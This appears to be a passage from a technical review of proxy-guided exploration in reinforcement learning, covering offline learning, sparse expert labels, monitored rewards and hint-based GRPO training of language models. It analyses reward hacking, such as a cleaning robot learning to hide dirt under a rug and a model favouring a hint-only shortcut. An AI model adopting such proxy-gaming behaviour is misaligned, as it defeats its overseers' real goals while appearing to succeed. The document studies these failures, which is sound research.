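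Both agents pursue the game's score, so the shortfall comes from separating the two policies, not from a misleading proxy. It may therefore occur even with a perfect proxy. The choice of proxy can still change the size of the shortfall, because it affects how many alternatives the data include.

#### What causes the shortfall

Ostrovski and colleagues first tested whether the passive agent failed because it learned from its own bad targets. They gave it the active agent's targets, so both networks trained on identical inputs and outputs. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Errors in the targets therefore make the problem worse but are not its main cause. This suggests that lowering the target values may not be enough, and that a pessimistic method should also restrict which actions the final policy takes.

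The variety of actions in the data mattered more. When the active agent chose random actions more often, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Making the game randomly repeat the previous action had no substantial effect, presumably because it doesn't add new actions to the data. A larger replay buffer helped somewhat but mostly delayed the failure.

In another version, both agents started with the same trained weights. The active agent stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive agent trained on the resulting data. Although the passive agent began as a good player, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. The data contained millions of examples of the preferred actions and very few of the others, so further training changed the estimates for the rare actions with little data to keep them accurate.

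The collapse also occurred when the passive agent learned only to predict the frozen policy's returns, which is ordinary supervised learning without a maximum over actions or estimated targets. The prediction error on the data fell while the agent's play got worse. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that a final policy is good, and a designer has to test the policy in the environment.

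On four small control tasks, wider networks tended to reduce the gap between the agents and deeper ones to increase it. A larger network may therefore remove the bias from state weighting without closing this gap. The gap also shrank when the passive agent reused the lower layers of the active agent's network, and it disappeared when the passive agent trained only the last layer. So although shared layers let proxy rewards influence the final policy in SAC-X, they might also make its learning more stable.

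#### Letting the final policy collect some of the data

Ostrovski and colleagues then let the passive agent play as well and mixed its own transitions into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when these transitions made up 10% to 20% of each batch, and disappeared when they made up half.

Having the final policy collect some of the data suits guided exploration, since the proxy can still determine most of it. The final policy's episodes are useful even before it finds any true reward, because its failures correct overestimates. DEEP and ICES already involve the final policy in data collection, and so does SAC-X whenever the scheduler picks the main task. Decoupled DQN doesn't, and it failed on every Hallway task, but Schäfer and colleagues didn't test whether that was the reason.

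The percentages are shares of each training batch, not of the interaction budget. Each agent filled its own buffer, so the passive agent could draw its 10% from a large amount of experience. A robot that runs the final policy in 10% of its episodes would have much less of this data and might benefit less. The experiment also used a good policy to collect data. With a misleading proxy, the final policy's own episodes would correct its overestimates but wouldn't necessarily lead it to the states the proxy had missed.

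*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the tandem design to agents that learn a model of the environment. It compares an active agent that collects its own data, a tandem agent that receives the same batches in the same order, and a third agent that samples from the active agent's complete final buffer from the start of training. The third agent therefore has access to successful trajectories earlier than the other two. The paper describes learning from one's own rollouts as a self-correction mechanism, because an active agent can adapt its model after acting on a mistaken prediction.

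### When ordinary learners do well on another policy's data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. Their framework, ExORL, collects data with a policy that explores without any task reward. It then computes the true reward for every stored transition and trains a final policy on the result, with no further interaction.

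One study compared nine ways of collecting data on simulated control tasks. One method chose random actions, and the others used bonuses for novelty, for covering many states or for learning a variety of skills. In the main experiments, each method collected a million transitions. Five learners then trained on the data, with ten seeds each. Three were designed for fixed datasets, one imitated the data, and the last was TD3, which does not penalize actions missing from the data.

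TD3 usually did best. On tasks where a cart swings up a pole or an arm reaches for a target, it matched or exceeded agents that collected their own data. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, it remained well below the optimum. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data reduce extrapolation and let the learner combine parts of different trajectories more freely.

The tandem experiments and ExORL differ in their environments and algorithms, but the data probably explain most of the contrast. The active agent in a tandem experiment mostly takes the action it currently estimates to be best, while most of the collectors in ExORL seek variety. Yarats and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the environment and the learners the same. TD3+BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, was the best learner on data from an agent trained on a single task, but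 plain TD3 did better on exploratory data.

A task proxy probably produces data closer to the tandem case, since it keeps sending the agent to the same places. An ordinary learner is therefore likely to struggle on proxy-guided data unless the collecting policy also tries many alternatives. But diversity alone isn't enough. On the arm task, random actions gave better data than any of the exploration bonuses, because the bonuses drove the arm outside its workspace, where it earned little reward.

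Yarats and colleagues replaced part of the single-task data with exploratory data, keeping the total at a million transitions. With a relatively small share of exploratory data, TD3 matched the result of TD3+BC on the task for which the rest of the data was gathered. TD3+BC and imitation didn't use the mixture effectively. A learner that stays near the recorded behaviour has difficulty when that behaviour comes from several policies, most of which were not trying to do the task.

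Exploratory data cover many possible mistakes in advance, while the final policy's own data show which mistakes it actually makes. In a small environment, exploration may cover nearly all the mistakes the final policy makes, but in a large one, collecting data from the final policy is likely to be a more efficient use of the budget.

### Measuring the effect by swapping the proxy

None of these experiments directly measures proxy bias, but a simple design would. Keep the environment, the true reward, the learner and the number of interactions fixed. Collect one dataset with each proxy, train a final policy on each dataset, and compare the true returns. In the notation of *Collect & Infer*, the bias of proxy p relative to a reference is

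bias(p) = J( I( D(C_ref) ) ) − J( I( D(C_p) ) )

where C_p is collection guided by p, D is the resulting data and I is the learner. A negative number means that the proxy helped. In the go-or-stay example, with the task's own mix as the reference, the bias is 0.6.

Comparing proxy-guided data collection with collection guided by the true reward alone shows whether the proxy helps at all. Comparing it with collection that uses no task information, as in ExORL, shows whether the proxy's information about the task makes up for narrower data. Each comparison needs several seeds, because a single run may find or miss a success by chance.

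Testing for this bias also requires more than one data budget. In ExORL's tests on a simulated two-legged walker, with budgets from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, a method that learns diverse skills gave the best data at small budgets. At large budgets, the best data came from a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching states it predicts badly. A proxy could likewise look harmful early in training and harmless later, or the reverse.

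If one proxy leads to a worse policy than another, its data may have missed important states, or the learner may have misused the data it had. To tell which, a researcher could add the same successful trajectories to every dataset. All the datasets would then contain what a good policy needs, so missing states couldn't explain any remaining gap in performance. The researcher could next retrain with reweighted data, with a rule against actions that are rare in the data, or with some episodes from the final policy, and see which change closes the gap.

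#### The closest existing comparisons

Yarats and colleagues come closest to this measurement, although they studied whether data for one task can serve another. They collected one dataset with an agent that maximised a reward for standing, and another without any task reward. They then trained final policies for standing, walking, running and flipping. The second, exploratory dataset improved performance by 106% on average.

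The reward for standing resembles an incomplete proxy for walking, since a walker has to stand first. In another experiment, the cheetah collected data while learning to run forwards, but the final policy had to run backwards, which resembles a proxy that rewards the opposite of the intended behavior. In both cases, data from an agent that pursued only the other task's reward gave poor results.

Adding an exploration bonus to the collecting policy's reward made the standing data useful for walking, but clearly failed for running backwards. Splitting the data was more reliable. When a quarter of the transitions came from exploration without a task reward and the rest from the other task, TD3 did nearly as well as with exploratory data alone. This supports splitting the episodes between proxy-guided and reward-free exploration instead of giving one collecting policy the sum of both rewards.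 The bonus and the other task's reward may conflict when one policy receives both, whereas the proxy doesn't affect a separate exploring policy.

These comparisons still aren't a clean test. In the comparison between standing and exploration, the collecting algorithm changed along with the reward. The rewards were for other tasks, rather than proxies for the task the final policy had to learn. The comparisons also don't separate missing states from errors where data exist, because a policy that only ran forwards probably visited few of the states needed for running backwards.

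Schäfer and colleagues kept the learner fixed and varied how strongly the collecting policy's bonus counted and how fast it faded, but they did not vary whether it pointed towards the goal. A more direct test could use the twelve proxies that graduate students wrote for the cabinet task of Lee and colleagues, who used them only as part of a policy's objective. Using each proxy only to guide data collection, with the same learner and budget, would show how much of its effect reaches the final policy through the data alone.

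## When the true reward is an expert's verdict on a few episodes

The robot systems described so far can compute the true reward for every stored transition. Yarats and colleagues, for example, attached rewards to a million transitions after collecting them. Some tasks don't allow this. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) give the example of a clinical trial, where the reward is the patient's outcome and measuring it takes expensive medical tests. In other tasks the reward is an expert's judgement, and the expert may only have time to watch 100 of the 10,000 episodes in a buffer, which leaves the other 9,900 without a true reward.

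### Learning from a few labelled episodes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) calls this setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning and draws heavily on an informal essay of that name by Paul Christiano, one of its authors. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes but is scored on the rewards from all of them. The rewards it sees may be selected at random. In the active version, the agent requests the ones that would help it most.

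The simplest approach is to train only on the labelled episodes. All the rewards are then correct, but in the example above the learner discards 99% of the data. A behaviour that appears in 100 of the 10,000 episodes would have about one labelled example. Amodei and colleagues treat this approach as a baseline and expect it to learn very slowly.

The alternative is to fit a reward model, a network that predicts the expert's verdict from what happened in the episode. The system applies the model to the whole buffer and trains the final policy on the predictions. A small number of labels can be enough. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents for Atari games and simulated locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

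Unlabelled episodes are useful even without a reward model, because they show where actions lead. Amodei and colleagues suggest using them to improve value updates or to learn a model of the environment. The agent then needs labels only to learn how good those outcomes are.

A verdict on a whole episode also doesn't show which step led to it. The learner can assign the verdict to the last transition and zero to the others, but this works only if the last state shows everything the expert judged. Suppose a robot scratches a table halfway through an episode and the final camera image shows only a tidy room. A careful episode could end with the same image, so Q-learning averages the two verdicts. To prevent this, the state has to include a record of the damage, or the expert has to mark individual steps, which takes much longer.

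### How the proxy gets into the reward model

Write Ĵ for the expected return under the reward model, J for the true one, π\* for the best policy and π̂ for the final policy. Then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*) ] + [ Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

If training succeeds, the final policy scores at least as well as π\* under the reward model, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the model underrates π\* plus the amount by which it overrates the final policy. Both amounts will be small only if the expert judges episodes similar to those these two policies produce. But the expert labels episodes from a buffer that the proxy helped to fill, and it may contain few such episodes.

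This can go wrong for the office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use as an example. Suppose the proxy rewards removing visible dirt, and the robot vacuums in most episodes but pushes the dirt under a rug in 1% of them. If the expert labels 100 episodes drawn at random from the buffer, there is a 36% chance that none of them show the robot hiding dirt. In that case, the expert rejects episodes that end with dirt still visible and approves many of the others, so the model learns that an episode without visible dirt is probably good. It then predicts the same approval for hiding the dirt as for vacuuming. Hiding takes less time, so with discounting the final policy learns to hide the dirt every time, and the expert would approve none of its work.

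The proxy reward never appeared in the final policy's loss or targets, so this design passes the test for using a proxy only to guide exploration. But the reward model has in effect relearned the proxy from the expert's labels. Pessimistic learning wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the buffer contains 100 episodes in which the robot hides dirt, even though the expert labelled none of them.

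Amodei and colleagues are more optimistic about this case. They consider it important to find proxies that predict the true reward and to learn when those proxies are valid. Hiding a mess under a rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward, so they expect an agent trained on a reliable but sparse true reward to avoid doing it. This requires the expert to judge at least some episodes where the link breaks. They also suggest giving predicted rewards less weight when the model is uncertain. That would help if the model were uncertain about hidden messes, but a model based only on visible dirt could be confidently wrong.

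A related experiment in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn et al., 2017) suggests that directly fitted reward models are not always the best choice. The agent observes rewards in some settings but must also perform well in others without rewards. The method treats the agent's own behaviour in the labelled settings as demonstrations and infers the objective from them. On control tasks with camera images, it outperformed a reward model fitted directly to the labels. However, the experimenters chose the labelled settings, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a proxy.

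### Spending 100 labels

A better choice of episodes can prevent some of these errors without extra labels. Suppose the cleaning robot's buffer contains three kinds of behaviour. The expert likes it best when the robot moves the furniture to clean beneath it, but the proxy has made this behaviour rare because it is slow.

| Behaviour | Share of buffer | Expert approves | Labels if drawn at random (average) | Labels if spread evenly |
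|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums around the furniture | 98% | 60% | 98 | 34 |
| Moves the furniture and cleans beneath it | 1% | 90% | 1 | 33 |
| Pushes dirt under the rug | 1% | 0% | 1 | 33 |

To keep the calculation simple, suppose the system can tell the three kinds apart, estimates each kind's approval rate from that kind's labels, and chooses the kind with the highest estimate. It ignores any kind without labels, which avoids the rug problem.

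With random labels, no furniture-moving episode gets a label 36% of the time, and exactly one does 37% of the time. With only one label, the estimate for that behaviour is either 0 or 1. Overall, the system chooses to move the furniture only about 56% of the time, so the expected approval rate of the final policy is 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 60%, or about 77%. With evenly spread labels, the system picks the best behaviour more than 99% of the time, and the expected approval rate is almost 90%.

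Spreading the labels only slightly reduces accuracy for the common behaviour, raising the standard error of its estimated approval rate from 5 to 8 percentage points. For moving the furniture, the standard error is only 5 points with 33 labels, compared with 30 points with a single label.

The method depends on sorting episodes into kinds before the expert sees them, for example by their length or by which objects moved. If the sorting uses only the final image, the rug episodes end up in the same kind as ordinary vacuuming. Sorting into too many kinds leaves too few labels for each. With 50 kinds, each gets two labels, and a behaviour with a 60% approval rate gets two approvals 36% of the time. If 49 of the kinds are like this, about 18 of them will look perfect. The expert could judge a few episodes of each kind first, then use the remaining labels on the kinds that might still be best.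 Arbital's *Efficient feedback* similarly recommends focusing human attention on the cases most likely to be informative instead of on a random subset.

The expert should also label some episodes produced by the final policy. If that policy has learned to hide dirt, the first verdict on one of its episodes will be a rejection, whereas 100 random labels from the buffer might never reveal the problem. Labelling the final policy's episodes addresses the last bracket of the decomposition, where the model overrates the final policy. Spreading labels across the buffer mainly addresses the first bracket, by making it more likely that the expert sees something like the best policy. Neither helps with a behaviour that is not in the buffer.

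### Deciding when a label is worth its cost

Krueger and colleagues study an agent that must pay a fixed cost c each time it looks at its reward. Unseen rewards still count toward its total, so the agent aims to maximise all rewards minus all payments. They start with bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and there are no states. Over n rounds, the expected loss compared with always taking the best action and never looking is

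Regret = E[ Σ ( μ\* − Rₜ + c qₜ ) ],  summed over rounds t = 1 to n

where μ\* is the average reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and qₜ is 1 if the agent looks and 0 otherwise.

In the worst case, this regret grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are free to observe. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants. The difference comes from actions that are nearly equal. Comparing them adds little regret in an ordinary bandit, because they earn almost the same reward, but here each observation adds c however close they are.

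The best strategy is to look for a while and then stop permanently. If the agent doesn't look in one round, it knows no more in the next and has less time left to use any new information, so looking can only have become less worthwhile. Deciding when to stop is hard, because a single observation rarely changes which action seems best. An agent that considers one observation at a time therefore stops too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate m, the number of looks needed to change the agent's mind, and continue paying while

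c · m < α · (expected regret from committing now)

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. If c is 2, m is 40 and α is 1, the agent keeps looking as long as committing now would be expected to lose more than 80. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in the cost.

When actions also lead to new states, some rewards are not worth observing, however small the penalty for each observation. Krueger and colleagues built an environment shaped like a long Y, where the agent has to walk down the stem before choosing a branch, so only the rewards at the two ends can affect its decision. Methods that estimated how much observing each reward could improve the policy did better here than methods that observed every state equally often. On a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the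 same methods earned higher returns but observed rewards so often that the penalties made them do worse overall. When the penalty was high, never observing rewards did remarkably well on the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent started with optimistic beliefs about the rewards. Krueger and colleagues caution that these small tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the opposite case, where the fork comes early. Every later reward then affects the value of the first choice, so the agent should observe all of them. Both examples suggest that an expert judging stored episodes should skip the parts that all reasonable policies share and concentrate on what happens after the policies diverge.

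Krueger and colleagues' agent can request the reward only for its current action, so it must decide immediately whether to do so. If episodes are stored in a replay buffer, an expert can judge any of them later, once the system has narrowed down which behaviours might be best.

### Rewards that the agent sees only under some conditions

An agent can't always see a reward by requesting it. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot that gets feedback only when its owner is home or it is near a working sensor. Spilling water is just as bad when the robot gets no feedback. In their framework, a separate process called the monitor determines which rewards the agent sees. The agent can influence the monitor, for instance by pressing a button. They call the observed signal a proxy reward, but in the cases considered here it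 is either the true reward or nothing.

They tested several versions of Q-learning on a 3 × 3 grid with a goal worth 1, cells worth −10 in the harder environments, and a penalty of 0.2 for each monitored step. When the agent treated missing rewards as zero, it walked across the −10 cells without requesting to see the reward. When it skipped updates for missing rewards, it learned to navigate only while monitored, so it kept incurring the monitoring penalty. A version that replaced missing rewards with the average reward observed earlier for the same state and action found the best policy in every environment. Convergence is guaranteed if the agent can keep reaching every state, every reward is visible under some condition, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

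Treating missing rewards as zero would be just as harmful in the cleaning example. If the system stored the 9,900 unjudged episodes with a reward of 0, each behaviour's estimated approval rate would depend mostly on how many of its episodes the expert had judged.

A reward model of this kind still needs the right observations. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it presses a button, which carries a penalty. If it begins with high estimates for everything, a common way to encourage exploration, it collects the nearby coin repeatedly. Because it never sees the reward, its estimate never falls and the agent has no reason to go further. Exploration that relies on value estimates is therefore circular, because the agent needs to explore to correct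 them.

Their solution is to keep exploration independent of rewards. The agent finds the state-action pair that it has visited least often and computes

β = log t / N

where t is the number of steps so far and N is how often it has visited that pair. If β exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for the pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated true value. After 10,000 steps, β is 4.6 for a pair visited twice and 0.46 for one visited 20 times, so exploration becomes rarer as the counts grow. To reach each pair quickly, the agent learns a separate value function with a reward of 1 for visiting that pair, which it can always observe.

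They compared this method with five alternatives, including novelty bonuses, on small environments with five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid half of the nonzero rewards at random. Another had several experts, only one of whom was available at a time. Over 100 seeds, only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. However, it requires a table of states and repeated visits to every pair, which is impractical for a robot with cameras.

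The agent may never be able to see some rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent assume the lowest possible value for any reward it has never seen. If one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to something it can never observe, the agent chooses the gold, even if the third path leads to a greater treasure. Used alone, this rule would also discourage actions whose rewards can be observed but only with difficulty, so the method alternates it with a second learner that tries to observe every reward that can be observed.

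The method performed better than the one from *Beyond Optimism* on four dozen benchmarks, and it has the first bound for this setting on how much experience an agent needs. Its exploration bonus includes a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits on which the agent saw the reward. A state-action pair with 1,000 visits but only four observed rewards gets a term of 1/2, instead of the 1/32 or so it would get if every visit counted. A system with an expert could use the same idea to guide both exploration and labelling. Behaviour that the proxy has made common would still count as unfamiliar until the expert had judged it.

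These methods all use tables, so they learn nothing about one state from rewards seen in another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses function approximation, which lets an agent generalise from states where it sees rewards to states where it doesn't. This makes learning feasible in large environments, but it also allows the error in the rug example, where the model extended the expert's approval of vacuuming to hiding the dirt.

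## Guided exploration in language-model training

When a program can check every attempt, expert time isn't the bottleneck. In mathematics, for example, a checker can compare a language model's final answer with the known one and give a true reward of 1 or 0 with almost no computation. But on hard problems, the model almost never receives a reward of 1. A guide, such as a hint in the prompt, can make right answers more common during training. The collecting policy is then the model with the guide, and the final policy is the same model without it.

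### Comparing answers within a group

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and the checker scores them. The group-relative advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

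A model with success rate p gets at least one correct answer in a group of G attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.001, a group of eight contains a correct answer 0.8% of the time. If a guide raises p to 0.2, this increases to 83%.

Groups without a success are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in one training set. When the model was rewarded for more random word choices, the randomness grew out of control and the hard problems remained unsolved. Adding easier problems slowed progress on the hard ones, because training mostly improved what the model could already do.

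When the number of answers is fixed, guided attempts also take the place of unguided ones. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that guidance then makes finding a success more likely if and only if guided attempts succeed more often than unguided ones. This condition does not cover whether the model can later succeed without the guide.

Methods differ in whether the guide for exploration is also used in the training update. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) uses scores for each reasoning step to direct a search, but trains the model on solutions with the right final answer. Qu and colleagues put part of a human solution in the prompt and reward only the final answer. Neither method uses the guide to calculate the reward. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts grading criteria in the prompt and also calculates the reward from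 them. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds another model's solutions to the group of solutions used for training. Their reward comes only from the checker, but the model learns to imitate their text.

### Search guided by scores for each step

Zhang and colleagues' system searches a tree of partial solutions, where each branch adds one reasoning step. A process reward model, which is a network that scores unfinished solutions, directs the search towards promising branches. The score after step k is

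vₖ = max( vₖ₋₁ + wₖ, 0 ),  with wₖ = (1 − vₖ₋₁)(1 − 2eₖ) / (mₖ + 1)

Here eₖ runs from 0 for a correct step to 1 for a wrong one, and mₖ is the number of steps still needed. The score starts at 0. In a solution with three correct steps, it rises to 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the second step is wrong instead, two steps are still needed, and the score falls from 0.33 to 0.11.

After each search, the system keeps the solutions with the right final answer and trains the language model to imitate them. It then retrains the process reward model on the new search trees and repeats the cycle. Zhang and colleagues report that, within the same budget, their search was more accurate than picking the best of several complete answers. Their training also outperformed two earlier self-training methods.

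The step scores don't appear in the language model's loss, so the design meets the criterion for using a proxy only to guide exploration. But imitation can still transfer the guide's biases to the model, as in HuGE, because the model learns to use each method about as often as the search finds it.

### Partial solutions as hints

POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, is closer to a pure case of guided exploration, since the model never trains to reproduce the guide's text. It works as follows:

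1. Collect problems on which the model fails in all 128 attempts.
2. For each problem, try the opening part of a human-written solution as a hint, at several lengths. Keep the shortest hint that leads to at least one right answer. If none does, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Train with GRPO on an equal mix of problems with and without hints, and reward only right final answers.

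The table gives success rates in percent. The hard problems are the ones used in training, but the model attempts them without hints. HMMT 2025 is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with and without hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
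| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| The same, with hints added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |

When the model trained only on hard problems, the hints added just two points to its success rate on a single attempt. They did more to increase the number of problems it could solve at least once in 16 attempts, and they prevented most of the harm from adding easy problems. Training the model to imitate the same human solutions worked less well than training without them, so here the solutions were useful for guiding exploration but not as training targets.

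Qu and colleagues argue that practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them because a hint takes the model to a point from which it can learn to finish the solution. Later, the model only has to reach a similar point without help. This is easier for models that check and redo earlier steps, because their hinted answers also work through parts of the problem closer to its start.

To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or paraphrase any part of the hint. It then did better on hinted problems and worse on unhinted ones. The hint and the reward were the same, but the answers overlapped less with what the model might write without a hint. As with robots, the final policy benefits only if the guided data cover states it can reach on its own.

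### Rubrics and outside solutions

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single right answer to check against. For these, Zhou and colleagues use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. In their example, where the task is to introduce reinforcement learning, explaining the agent, environment and reward earns 6 points, a clear step-by-step structure earns 3, and confusing the environment with the reward loses 7. A second language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total divided by the highest possible score. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 6/9, or 0.67.

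RuscaRL guides exploration by showing the model criteria from a rubric while it writes. In a group of eight answers, the first gets all of the criteria, the last gets none, and the rest get evenly spaced shares. The rubric also determines the reward, which is the true reward only if the rubric fully defines success. Otherwise, the system optimises a proxy, and an omission in the rubric affects the exploration and the objective in the same direction. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics for the non-medical tasks, so such errors are a real possibility.

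LUFFY, a method from Yan and colleagues, groups seven of the model's own answers with one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The dataset includes only DeepSeek-R1 solutions with the right final answer. LUFFY calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The outside solution's advantage is 0.875 if all seven of the model's own answers fail and zero if they all succeed, so the model imitates it only when at least one of its own answers fails.

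A proper importance ratio would divide the learning model's probability for each token (a word or part of a word), π, by DeepSeek-R1's probability for the same token. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, partly because the two models may divide text into tokens differently. The ratio is then π, which gives unlikely tokens very little weight, so they replace π with π/(π + 0.1). For a token with a probability of 0.01, this raises the weight in the gradient from 0.01 to about 0.08.

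LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for the same training without outside solutions. The paper's main reported gain, 6.4 points, is larger because it compares LUFFY with earlier published methods. On a difficult set of problems, a weaker model learned with LUFFY but earned no reward without it. However, LUFFY mixes exploration with imitation, because the update directly raises the probability of another model's text and the altered ratio doesn't correct for how that text was chosen.

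### Learning to answer without the hint

A model writes different answers when given a hint, and training has to account for this. GRPO multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the old model, which wrote it. A designer has to decide, for each of the two probabilities, whether to include the hint in the prompt.

#### Keeping the hint in both probabilities

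The simplest choice is

π(y | x, g) / π_old(y | x, g)

POPE and *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use this ratio for hinted problems. The latter adds hints only when a group would otherwise contain no success. The update is correct for hinted problems, but the final policy won't have hints.

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) gives an example of how training with hints can go wrong. The model can use a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, or a robust method that works, say, 30% of the time either way. Training on hinted problems favours the shortcut, which is useless once the hints are removed. An equal mix of hinted and unhinted problems still favours the shortcut, because it succeeds 50% of the time on average and the robust method only 30%.

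The example assumes that the model chooses the shortcut equally often with and without the hint. A real model can behave differently under the two prompts, which may be why POPE's mix works in practice. The hints can also change, as in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a second model to write them and rewards hints that lead to success without making the answer depend too heavily on them.

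#### Correcting with an importance ratio

The ratio that corrects for the hint is

π(y | x) / π_old(y | x, g)

Let p be the success rate without the hint and q the rate with it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, at the start of an update, a hinted success has an average weight of p/q and a hinted failure has an average weight of (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p = 0.001 and q = 0.2, the hint makes successes 200 times as common, but each has an average weight of only 1/200, or 0.005. Each hinted failure has an average weight of 1.25.

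Exact correction removes the bias, but the average update is then no larger than it would be without hints, so the average signal from a nearly impossible problem stays weak. The larger weight on failures doesn't change this, because an unbiased estimate has the same average however the data were collected. Hints can still make the updates less noisy, provided they lead to answers that the model might have found by itself.

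In their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues apply the ratio to each token separately, which is a much weaker correction. If every token in a 500-token answer is 1% less likely without the hint, the whole answer should have a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Applied separately, the ratio gives each token a weight of 0.99, so the answer keeps nearly all its influence. This makes learning easier but leaves some of the bias that the exact ratio would remove. The token ratios can vary more as the hint gets longer, so they recommend using the shortest hint that produces a success.

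A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 595 problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. It averaged 27.8% on three other mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO, 30.3% with a version of POPE, and 31.7% with the corrected ratio. On the training problems, the success rates were 1.0%, 6.8% and 6.2%, respectively.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the corrected method again did best on the benchmarks, scoring 25.2% against 24.0% for POPE and 23.5% for GRPO. But it solved only 1.3% of the hard training problems, compared with 6.1% for POPE, so the correction may have removed most of what the model could learn about them from the hints. The paper's claim that methods without the correction fall below GRPO on smaller models holds for some of them, but POPE stayed slightly ahead of GRPO on average at both smaller sizes. These comparisons used a single run each.

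*Beacon* (2026) uses the same corrected ratio to train a model that reasons about images. Jiang and colleagues' robot method uses a compromise between this ratio and the one that keeps the hint.

#### Dropping the hint from both probabilities

RuscaRL calculates both probabilities as if the criteria had never been in the prompt:

π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

This ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so a hinted success gets full weight even if the model would almost never have written it without the hint. In the example with p = 0.001 and q = 0.2, successes have on average 200 times the weight that an exact correction would give them. The update therefore moves the model strongly towards the kind of answer the hint favoured. An uncorrected policy gradient has the same bias in the two-route example.

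Zhou and colleagues compared the three ratios on medical questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Both benchmarks use language models as judges.

| Training | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Rubric reward, no criteria in the prompt | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| Criteria in both probabilities | 45.7 | 55.7 |
| Criteria in the old probability only (corrected ratio) | 44.8 | 53.8 |
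| Criteria in neither probability | 56.4 | 65.3 |

The ratio with the strongest theoretical justification did worst, even worse than training without criteria in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its high variance. Agrawal and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they dropped the hint from both probabilities, the updates became unstable and the reward collapsed.

Several differences between the two settings could explain this. Rubrics give partial credit, so a group can provide a signal even if no answer is perfect. RuscaRL's criteria describe a good answer without supplying its text, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' hints contain part of the solution. RuscaRL also removes the criteria early in training, which limits how long the biased updates continue. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

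#### Fading the hint out

RuscaRL multiplies each answer's share of the criteria by

1 / ( 1 + exp( 125 (t − 0.2) ) )

where t is the fraction of training completed. This factor falls from 92% to 8% between t = 0.18 and t = 0.22, so the model spends most of its training without the criteria. Leaving all the criteria in the prompt throughout training gave much worse results.

Once the hint is gone, the model trains on its own answers, and the mismatch disappears. However, it starts from the habits it learned with the hint. If it no longer tries a better method, the group contains no examples of it to reward. If it still can't solve the problem without the hint, the model will again produce groups with no successful answers.

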